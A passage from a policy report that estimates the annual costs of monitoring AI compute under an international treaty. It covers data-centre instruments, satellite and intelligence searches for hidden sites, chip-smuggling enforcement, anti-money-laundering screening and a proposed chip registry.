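Only the location estimate in the table comes from published prices. The range for re-running is based on a judgement about how long the samples would be, and the other estimates follow from the assumptions above.

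| Device | Cost per chip per year | Annual cost for the campus | Share of computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | $0.08–0.38 | $3,000–15,000 | Under 0.03% |
| Enclosures | $7–70 | $0.3–2.8 million | None, apart from slower repairs |
| Taps on outside links | $6–31 | $0.3–1.3 million | None |
| Taps on internal links | $50–250 | $2–10 million | None, if they only copy data |
| Re-running samples | $20–200 | $0.8–8 million | 0.1–1% |

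Monitoring the campus would cost about $1.3 million a year at the lowest estimates, without taps on internal links, and about $22 million at the highest, with every device. The world has 40 million running H100-equivalents, 400 times as many as the campus, so the global cost would be between about $500 million and $9 billion a year. Older chips do less work each, so the world has more than 400 times as many racks as the campus. Internal taps and re-running account for most of the upper figure, and neither has a market price yet.

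### What a 1 per cent overhead costs

Slowing the chips down can easily cost more than the monitoring devices themselves. The world is spending roughly $700 billion on AI data centres in 2026. If monitoring used 1 per cent of their computing power and owners bought 1 per cent more capacity to make up for it, they would spend an extra $7 billion a year. That is 14 times the IAEA's operational regular budget for 2026, which is about $500 million. An overhead of 0.07 per cent, equivalent to every chip standing idle for six hours a year, would cost as much as the IAEA's budget.

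Spending in 2026 may be a poor guide to a normal year because owners are expanding so quickly. Depreciation of existing chips gives a lower figure. Forty million H100-equivalents, valued at the 2025 price and depreciated over four years, lose about $310 billion in value a year. One per cent of that is $3.1 billion, which excludes buildings and electricity but is still six times the IAEA's budget. Companies would bear most of this cost, so that share would not appear in the monitoring body's accounts.

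Owners already pay for some of this equipment, however. Cloud companies meter their customers' use to bill them, and record network traffic to find faults and intruders. Many newer chips have built-in identity keys, and some can run work in a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Nvidia's location tool builds on these security features and on software that customers use to check the health of their chips. Only the extra work done for the monitors should count as a cost of the regime. If owners already paid three-quarters of a 1 per cent overhead for their own reasons, the remaining quarter would cost $1.75 billion a year at the 2026 rate of spending, or three and a half times the IAEA's budget.

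The owner of existing equipment can also change its settings and edit its records. Rival governments would want devices that neither the owner nor the other government could secretly alter, and would pay extra for them. Checking the devices need not be expensive. By the sampling formula, taking apart 300 taps from a large batch gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 per cent of the batch. At $1,000 per tap, the destroyed taps would cost $300,000 per batch, or $600,000 if Washington and Beijing each insisted on its own sample.

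## Satellites and intelligence: national technical means

Inspectors and fixed instruments can monitor only the sites they have access to. To find undeclared data centres, a regime would rely mainly on states' own satellites, intercepted signals and human sources. Governments already pay for all of these for other reasons, so the cost depends heavily on how much of that spending is attributed to compute monitoring.

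### How states would look for undeclared sites

Satellites can search territory that inspectors are not allowed to enter. Optical satellites photograph buildings in detail, infrared sensors pick up heat, and radar satellites produce images at night and through cloud. A large data centre is conspicuous because it needs a lot of land and a substation, and nearly all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but still gives satellites many chances to photograph the work.

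Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic emissions, might pick up an order for servers or a conversation between engineers. Human sources, such as a builder or a disaffected employee, can explain what a building is for, which is often unclear from a photograph. An intelligence service would usually need to combine these methods. A satellite image might show a new building with heavy cooling, an intercepted message might link it to a chip buyer, and an informant might confirm what is inside. The monitoring body would then have good grounds for a challenge inspection.

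Treaties can make this work easier. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses in which states promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and seven that banned concealment. All 17 were in treaties between two states. Including such promises in a compute treaty with many members would have no precedent among these treaties, but it would be worthwhile because each member could then search with fewer satellites and spies.

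Intelligence is useful to the monitoring body only if a government shares it. An intelligence service may withhold it to protect an informant, or because its government wants to avoid a quarrel. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that anomalies in monitoring data trigger inspections automatically. That would help with declared sites and the power grid, but a secret site might produce no such data, and some government would still have to reveal what it knew.

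### What Epoch AI can find with public information

Epoch AI's count of data centres gives an idea of what a search can achieve without secret intelligence. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the project in November 2025 with 13 American sites. About a year later, the project covered 99 sites in several countries.

Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases. If they know only a site's rough location, they search for it on satellite images. In one case, they had read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta campus in Ohio, they also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

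Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Once the researchers have found a site, they estimate its size from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. For one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of it, although manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers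 at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and got 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much.

Permits help catch such mistakes. American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

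These results are weak evidence of how well satellites could find a data centre that its owner wanted to hide. Epoch AI's list covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, but most of that is in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. A state with a secret site would not release such information. The small number of Chinese sites on the list is a better guide to what satellites can find when public documents are lacking.

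Private firms do similar work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a model, based partly on satellite images, that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI do not always agree, even about sites that nobody is hiding. According to *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

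### Which sites are too small to pick out

Epoch AI often misses sites below 100 megawatts, or about 110,000 H100-equivalents. A government with sharper satellite images and its own intelligence should do better, perhaps finding many sites of a few tens of megawatts. But a site below about 10 megawatts uses no more power than many factories, and its cooling equipment may look like that of any other industrial building. Some data centers, even large ones, have little cooling equipment visible outside.

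As a rough judgement, satellites alone are good at finding sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, unreliable between 10,000 and 100,000, and poor below 10,000. They have no realistic chance of finding a cluster near MIRI's limit of 16. Clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents hold about a fifth of the world's AI compute, on the assumptions used earlier to count clusters.

How much this matters depends on the limit the regime enforces. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half its peak speed, would take 116 days to reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP common in domestic rules, but only 28 hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty that banned only the largest training runs could therefore rely heavily on satellites to find secret sites. Under MIRI's draft, a site too small for satellites to find could break the ban in little more than a day, so the regime would have to depend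 more on human sources and on tracking chips.

### What commercial satellite pictures would cost

A monitoring body without its own satellites could buy images, as the IAEA does. A new high-resolution image of one site typically costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, depending on its sharpness, the area covered and the urgency. The table uses $1,000 per image.

| What the monitoring body photographs | Pictures a year | Annual cost |
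|---|---|---|
| 120 largest campuses, weekly | 6,240 | $6 million |
| 500 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, weekly | 26,000 | $26 million |
| 10,000 suspicious places, once each | 10,000 | $10 million |

Even the first row would require more than twice as many satellite images as the IAEA bought in 2025, but it would cost less than one resident team of inspectors.

Photographing whole countries in detail would be far more expensive. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so photographing it once at $10 to $25 per square kilometre would cost about $100 million to $240 million. It would be cheaper for the monitoring body to start with free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme, and then buy detailed pictures only of the places that looked suspicious. Sentinel-2 images are too blurred to show individual fans, but Epoch AI uses them to spot land clearing and new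 buildings.

Government contracts are much larger because they cover every kind of target. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, signed a ten-year contract with the imagery company Maxar, since renamed Vantor, worth up to $3.24 billion, or an average of up to $324 million a year. If compute monitoring used a tenth of the pictures, its share would be up to $32 million a year, close to the $36 million for the last two rows of the table.

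Many of the best suppliers of satellite images are American or European, and their governments can restrict what they sell. China would be unlikely to rely on them for evidence against the United States, and would use its own satellites instead.

### How much AI helps with the pictures

Software can now do most of the initial review of these images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, took over much of the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, Maven, in 2023. Few measurements of Maven's performance are public. In early 2024, Bloomberg reported that it correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in snow, compared with 84 per cent overall for the army's human analysts. Those figures are old by the standards of AI, and a large data centre is much easier to see than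 a tank, but they show that a system's accuracy can fall sharply in conditions that differ from its training.

False alarms matter more in this search than in most because secret data centres would be extremely rare. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, 50 of which are undeclared data centres, and software flags 90 per cent of those data centres and 1 per cent of the other buildings. It would flag 45 data centres and about 10,000 other buildings, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

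The software would still save a great deal of work. Examining all one million buildings at 15 minutes each would take analysts about 156 working years and cost roughly $55 million, assuming $350,000 a year per analyst. Checking only the flagged buildings would take 1.6 working years and cost about $550,000. However, analysts would never look at the five data centres the software would have missed.

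The next step, inspecting the suspected sites, is harder to speed up. If the analysts cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms, about 100 innocent buildings and up to 45 real data centres would remain. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year, so visiting them all would take about seven years. Better software would shorten the list, and so would a single good informant. AI makes searching the images cheap, but it doesn't remove the need for other kinds of intelligence.

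### What governments spend on intelligence

American intelligence spending consists of the National Intelligence Program, which serves the president and other policymakers, and the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The government publishes the totals but almost no breakdown of them. Fiscal years run from October to September, so fiscal 2026 ended two months ago.

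| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, appropriated | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026, partly requested | $81.9 billion (requested) | $30.9 billion (appropriated) | $112.8 billion |
| 2027, requested | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The 2025 figures and the national request for 2026 come from *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the 2026 military figure. For 2027, the national figure comes from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the military figure from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.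 The 2027 military request is 62 per cent above the 2026 appropriation. Congress may not grant all of it, so 2025 is the safest base for estimates.

The last public breakdown is from 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the budget request for the national program. The *Washington Post* published summary tables but withheld about 90 per cent of the document, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013). Of the $52.6 billion requested, $14.7 billion was for the Central Intelligence Agency, $10.8 billion for the National Security Agency and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office.

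Dark Reading's *U.S. Spy Agencies Spend $37 Billion on Data* (2013) breaks the same money down by activity. Collecting data took $25.3 billion, processing it $6.1 billion and analysing it $6.2 billion. The National Reconnaissance Office's share included $2.12 billion for satellite imagery, and the NGA planned to spend $930 million on data analysis.

These proportions limit how much AI could save. Processing and analysis made up 23 per cent of the 2013 request. By the savings rule used for inspections, making all of that work ten times cheaper would still leave 79 per cent of the total cost, because satellites, antennas and informants would cost as much as before. The proportions may have changed since 2013, but no newer breakdown is public.

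Much less is known about other countries' spending. Britain publishes a combined total for its three main agencies, recently around £4 billion a year. China and Russia publish no comparable figures. China has a large fleet of imaging satellites and could clearly watch American data centres, but any figure for the cost would be a guess.

### Why extra satellites may be unnecessary

The arms treaties of the late 1980s raised the same problem of shared costs. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1990 that an American optical imaging satellite cost about $1.5 billion and a radar satellite about $0.75 billion, including launch. It relied on unofficial sources because the real prices were secret. Adjusted for general inflation, these estimates are about $3.8 billion and $1.9 billion today, although satellite prices may not have risen with inflation.

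Some senators wanted more imaging satellites. An initiative linked to the INF Treaty would have raised the number in orbit from two or three to between five and twelve. Because low-orbit satellites wore out quickly, this would have meant buying one to three a year indefinitely. At $1.5 billion each, they would have cost $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year in 1990 prices, or about $4 billion to $11 billion now. Even the low end is well above the office's highest estimate for inspections under all five treaties it studied.

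The Congressional Budget Office doubted that Congress would fund many new satellites to check the treaties. Existing satellites gathered most or all of the pictures needed, because military planners wanted those pictures anyway. Inspections and data exchanges would also provide some of the information that satellites had previously collected. And if a treaty closed bases and factories, satellites would have fewer places to watch.

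Its argument applies only partly to compute. A treaty would not necessarily close data centres, and their number is growing quickly. But the strongest reason for extra satellites in 1990 was that mobile missiles could move between pictures. Data centres do not move and take many months to build, so a picture every week or two is usually enough. More frequent pictures would not help much to detect chips installed inside an existing building.

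Politics could still inflate the official cost of monitoring. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that legislators who would reject a "spy satellite" might vote for a "verification satellite", although the two could be the same machine. An intelligence service might therefore use a compute treaty to pay for satellites it already wanted, and their cost would be counted as monitoring.

### Three ways to divide the bill

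The marginal cost is the net addition to a government's budget. For the United States, a middle estimate might be $500 million a year, made up of 1,000 extra analysts and officers at $350,000 each, $50 million for commercial satellite images, and $100 million for additional interception and human sources. A small programme with 200 staff, $20 million for images and $30 million for other collection would cost $120 million a year.

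If the government also bought one optical and one radar satellite at the updated 1990 prices, they would add about $700 million a year if they lasted eight years, the top of the Congressional Budget Office's range for such satellites. That would raise the middle estimate from $500 million to $1.2 billion a year. If they lasted only three years, they would add $1.9 billion a year. AI could lower staff costs more easily than satellite costs. If it did half of the staff's work at a tenth of the price, the $500 million programme would cost about $340 million.

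Assigning the monitoring regime a share of existing intelligence spending would include the cost of satellites and agencies that it uses but that would have been paid for anyway. The nearest published comparison is U.S. spending to counter the spread of illicit weapons. This was $6.7 billion, or 12.7 per cent, of the leaked intelligence budget request, according to Security Magazine's *Classified U.S. Intelligence 'Black Budget' Revealed* (2013). The same percentage of the 2025 national intelligence program is $9.3 billion. That money covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in many countries, so compute monitoring would probably need less. A quarter of that amount would be $2.3 billion, and a tenth would be $0.9 billion.

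Counting the whole budget as the cost of monitoring compute gives $101 billion, about a seventh of what the world is spending on AI data centres this year. This is plainly too high, since the same agencies also watch armies, terrorists and hackers, but it indicates the scale of the organisation behind the lower estimates. A state with no spy satellites or foreign intelligence service could not get the same results by hiring 1,000 analysts.

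| Method | Annual cost to the United States | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $120 million–1.2 billion; middle estimate $500 million | Planning a government budget |
| Share of existing spending | $0.9–9.3 billion; middle estimate $2.3 billion | Estimating the total economic cost |
| Whole budget | $101 billion | Judging what a state must already have |

All the middle estimates depend on judgements about staffing and shares that nobody outside government can check. But the choice of method matters more than the details, because using a share instead of the marginal cost multiplies the middle estimate by almost five.

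Under a treaty like MIRI's, China would also run its own search. If it spent as much as the United States, the marginal cost to both would be about $1 billion a year, and the share of existing spending would be about $4.6 billion.

A state guarding a monopoly would pay only for its own search, but that search would be harder. Without a register to compare with its satellite images, it would have to investigate every large data centre in rival countries, not only the unregistered ones. Its costs could easily approach $9.3 billion, the figure that corresponds to the whole American effort against illicit weapons.

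## Tracking chips through trade and money

Anyone who wants to run a hidden data centre must first buy the chips, ship them and pay for them. These steps leave records with companies, customs offices and banks, and a monitor can look for chips that disappear from those records.

### The records a chip leaves

Chip designers such as Nvidia give each chip a serial number, but they often do not sell to the final user. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a researcher from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

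| Step | Record | Who holds it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Production counts, serial number | Manufacturer and chip designer | Output of factories outside the regime |
| Server assembly | Invoice, list of chips in each server | Server maker | Sales to front companies |
| Export | Licence naming the user, customs entry | Licensing and customs agencies | False users, vague descriptions of goods |
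| Payment | Bank transfer, insurance policy | Banks and insurers | The real purchase, if the invoice is false |
| Operation | Electricity bill, repair claims | Utilities and suppliers | Chips in a building that already uses a lot of power |
| Resale or scrapping | Invoice or recycler's certificate, sometimes nothing | Buyer and seller | Private sales |

The records are most useful in combination. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Neither the import records nor the site visits alone would have revealed the gap of about 50,000, though the gap does not prove that anyone smuggled the rest. In another case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers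 through a company that lacked the capacity to store or use them.

Electricity bills allow a similar check. A thousand H100s use up to 2.5 megawatts with cooling, about as much as 2,000 American homes. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power would cost roughly $1.75 million a year. A buyer with a much smaller bill has probably put the chips somewhere else. A large bill is harder to interpret, because factories and bitcoin mines also use a lot of power.

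### How many chips smugglers move

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock. That many H100s in one place could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days.

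Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 per cent of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the total to about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, and gave about 700,000.

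The weakest input is the share of chip smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, with a range from 10 to 80, partly because investigators detect roughly a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud.

Smuggling has also outgrown early expectations. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, thought that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2024 is 169,000. Its estimate of the computing power smuggled tripled between 2024 and 2025. The trade may have slowed since then because the US loosened its export rules and several large schemes were disrupted.

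### What the United States spends on enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology and investigates violations. Its budget was $235 million in fiscal 2026, and it requested $450 million for 2027, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in 2026, including 25 officials overseas. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise this to $301 million and 669 positions, with 65 officials overseas. The unit enforces controls on many technologies besides AI chips.

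The budget requests of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are a poor guide to what it will receive. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million, 29 per cent more than the bureau got. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, which a permanent monitoring regime would need.

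CNAS (2025) estimated that the profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. The Supermicro allegations involve $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Even at the low end, the servers would bring in $1.25 billion above the manufacturer's price, ten times what the enforcement unit spends in a year, although the smugglers would have to share it with several middlemen.

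Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Recent results give this claim some support. Kessler reports that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than the enforcement budget he requested. But fines are an unreliable way to fund a permanent regime. A single settlement, with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, brought in $252 million. And if enforcement deterred violations, fines would fall, but the government would still have to pay the agents.

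### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters help track AI chips. It would require a security mechanism on exported chips, such as on-site audits, legal statements from companies or location checks. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and in November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text of the defence bill in December. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

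The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost of ten more BIS employees at $240,000 each a year, or $12 million over 2026–2031. It also estimates that companies' costs of supplying information would stay below $214 million a year, the level at which a federal mandate on business counts as expensive. The estimate for companies leaves out most of the cost of the tracking itself. Exporters already need a licence for these chips, so budget rules do not count new licence conditions as a mandate, even if meeting them is expensive.

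An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Commerce Department analyse the cost of the mechanisms and recommend an affordable set. For now, the best evidence is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing signals between chips and trusted servers did.

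The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its location tool. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.3 per cent of the world's AI chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

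Tracking could also create a security risk. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that connecting the protected part of each chip to a worldwide network of servers would give hackers a new way in. None of the cost estimates includes damage from a breach. Careful design could lower the risk, but customers would have reason to demand proof that the system was secure before trusting it with private data.

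### What anti-money-laundering costs and recovers

Banks already run a worldwide system for tracking criminal money. They check who their customers are, and software flags unusual payments. Analysts then review each alert and report the suspicious ones to a government agency. In the United States, that agency is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which received about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal 2023. A compute regime could use the same system to look for payments for undeclared chips.

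Estimates of the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance differ by about a factor of ten. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, surveyed financial firms and put worldwide spending at about $206 billion in 2023, including $61 billion in the United States and Canada. The GAO studied eleven American banks for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and found that compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at the largest. American banks' operating expenses are roughly $600 billion a year, and 1 per cent of that is $6 billion. If North America accounts for 30 per cent of the world's spending, as LexisNexis found, the worldwide total would be about $20 billion.

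Some of the difference is real, because LexisNexis also counted insurers, investment firms and checks for sanctions. But LexisNexis sells software and has an interest in large numbers, and the banks' own trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, supports the lower figure. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) reported that 19 banks, including some of the largest in the country, had spent $2.4 billion in a year. Governments spend far less. FinCEN's budget is about $190 million, although police, prosecutors and bank examiners add to the cost.

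The amount of money recovered is equally uncertain. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of laundered money, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol found in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that European Union countries ultimately confiscated 1.1 per cent of criminal profits. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol calculated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. His round figures are $3 trillion of criminal money, $3 billion recovered and $300 billion spent.

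Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had already challenged calculations of this kind in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018). They argued that nobody knows the amount of criminal money well enough to tell whether the system works. Defenders of the system also point out that bank records help convict criminals whose money the state never recovers, and that the checks deter others.

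The result depends almost entirely on which estimates are used. With compliance costs of $20 billion, Pol's $3 billion of recoveries would mean spending about $7 for each dollar recovered, not $100. If the whole world confiscated as large a share as the European Union, it would recover $33 billion, more than the compliance costs. The world probably confiscates a smaller share than that, so Pol is likely right that recoveries fall short of costs. But his ratio is much too precise for the evidence.

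For compute monitoring, how often payment tracking would expose a hidden cluster matters more than how much money it recovers. Nobody has published an estimate of that frequency.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose banks screen 10 million payments a year for servers, network equipment and data-centre power supplies, and 1,000 of those payments are for undeclared sites. The software flags 95 per cent of those 1,000 payments, but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. The share of alarms that are real is

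p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of payments that break the rules, t is the share of those that the software flags, and f is the share of innocent payments that it flags by mistake. Here the software would flag 950 guilty payments and about 100,000 innocent ones, so more than 99 per cent of the alarms would be false.

The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent $2.4 billion in a year and reviewed about 16 million alerts, or roughly $150 per alert. A simple alert probably costs less, because the money also paid for checks on new customers and other work. The banks reported about 4 per cent of the alerts to the government. At the typical bank, investigators followed up on about 4 per cent of the reports.

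Checking every alarm in the example, at $150 each, would cost about $15 million, or $16,000 for each illicit payment found. If banks screened a billion payments of every kind to find the same 1,000, the cost would rise to $1.5 billion. Tracking money is therefore affordable only if something else, such as a list of companies that have bought chips, narrows the search first.

### How much machine learning helps

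Banks have reported large reductions in false alarms from machine learning. In a 2018 trial described by Deloitte and United Overseas Bank, machine-learning software cut false alarms in transaction monitoring by 40 per cent and found 5 per cent more suspicious cases. Google Cloud announced in 2023 that HSBC had used its software to cut alerts by more than 60 per cent while finding two to four times as many suspicious cases. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graph Features* (Eddin and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on data from a real bank, a model removed 80 per cent of false alarms and kept more than 90 per cent of the genuine ones.

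These studies generally count an alarm as genuine if a bank's investigators found it suspicious, without requiring a conviction. A model can therefore score well by copying the investigators' judgments, including their blind spots. Most of the results come from banks and their suppliers. But the results predate current AI, so today's systems could well do better.

If Eddin and colleagues' model performed equally well in this example, it would leave about 20,000 false alarms and 855 alarms for illicit payments. Reviewing them would cost about $3 million instead of $15 million, but 96 per cent would still be false. Current AI could also do much of the reviewing by comparing invoices, company registers and shipping records. At $5 an alarm, reviewing all 101,000 original alarms would cost about $500,000.

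Somebody would still have to visit the companies that looked suspicious. Suppose AI removed 95 per cent of the remaining false alarms without dropping any illicit payments, leaving about 1,850 cases. If each of BIS's 25 overseas officials could check 50 companies a year, they would need about a year and a half to finish. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* found that BIS analysts already identify more suspect companies than its agents can inspect. Better software would lengthen that list and could increase the need for staff.

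### Whether a chip registry would be cheaper

A chip registry would list every AI chip by serial number, with its current owner and location. CNAS (2025) came close to proposing one, suggesting that companies notify BIS of each export, re-export and change of ownership. CSET likewise recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. Location checks would then show whether the chip was there, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that timing signals reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The registry's transfer records would have to cover those periods.

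Concentration in the chip industry keeps the cost down. One manufacturer and a handful of designers could supply the first entry for most chips, whereas financial surveillance in the United States alone involves about 9,000 banks and credit unions. The world added about 13 million AI chips in 2026. If each changes hands four times, companies would report 52 million transfers. Companies already scan serial numbers for stock-keeping and repairs, so an extra $1 to $5 per transfer seems reasonable, or about $50 million to $260 million a year. An office of 200 people would cost $48 million, using the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 per person, and a similar sum for software and security would bring the office's cost to about $100 million.

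On these assumptions, a registry would cost $150 million to $360 million a year, or $12 to $28 per new chip. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the price of an H100. The world's anti-money-laundering system, at the low estimate of $20 billion, costs at least 50 times as much as the registry would.

This comparison makes the registry look better than it should, because banks watch for every kind of crime and have already paid for their systems. Adding a narrow search for chip payments would cost only a few million dollars more. But a payment only shows that somebody bought something. A regime would do best to first build the registry, which identifies each chip by its serial number, and then use payment records to investigate owners whose chips go missing.

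Payment records are more useful when a company rents chips without taking possession of them. A registry could correctly list those chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without showing that the customer was in China. Bank and billing records could identify the customer, unless the customer paid through a front company. A registry would also miss China's own chips unless China reported them, and somebody would first have to find and enter the millions of chips already in use.

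The table also includes the cost of targeted payment screening and of the agents who follow up on leads. It assumes that all other countries together spend as much on enforcement as the United States.

| Part | Annual cost | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Registry office | $100 million | Monitoring body |
| Reports of transfers | $50–260 million | Chip designers, server makers, resellers and owners |
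| American enforcement | $122–301 million | US taxpayers |
| Enforcement elsewhere | $122–301 million | Other governments |
| Screening 10 million payments | $3–15 million | Banks |
| Total | $400 million–1 billion | |

Chip companies would probably pass their share of the cost on to the buyers of AI chips, who would hardly notice it. The burden would be heavier for a small reseller, which might need new software and a compliance officer to sell a few hundred chips a year.

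Governments would pay most of the rest, but they already spend some of it. BIS already spends its $122 million, and the agents this money funds also investigate other goods. If Congress granted the full enforcement request and BIS used all the extra money for AI chip enforcement, this would add $179 million a year to the American budget.

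## Adding up the annual bill

Some of the costs estimated so far overlap, so they can't all be added together as they stand. For example, the $19,000 for each day an inspector spends in the field already includes a share of the IAEA's central administration. Without that share, the IAEA's 2023 figures give about $15,300 a day, and administration can be listed separately. Re-running samples of declared work takes computing time from the chips' owners, so it should be counted under the burden on owners rather than under instruments.

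For governments, the estimate counts only the net increase in their budgets. It covers the annual cost of the regime for the chips and sites of late 2026, excluding one-time costs.

### Three designs

The narrow design consists mostly of inspections at the 120 or so declared campuses with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors might confirm that only approved chip models are in use, check security, and examine records of large training runs (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough if technology develops favourably, but a regime will more likely have to cover much more computing power over time.

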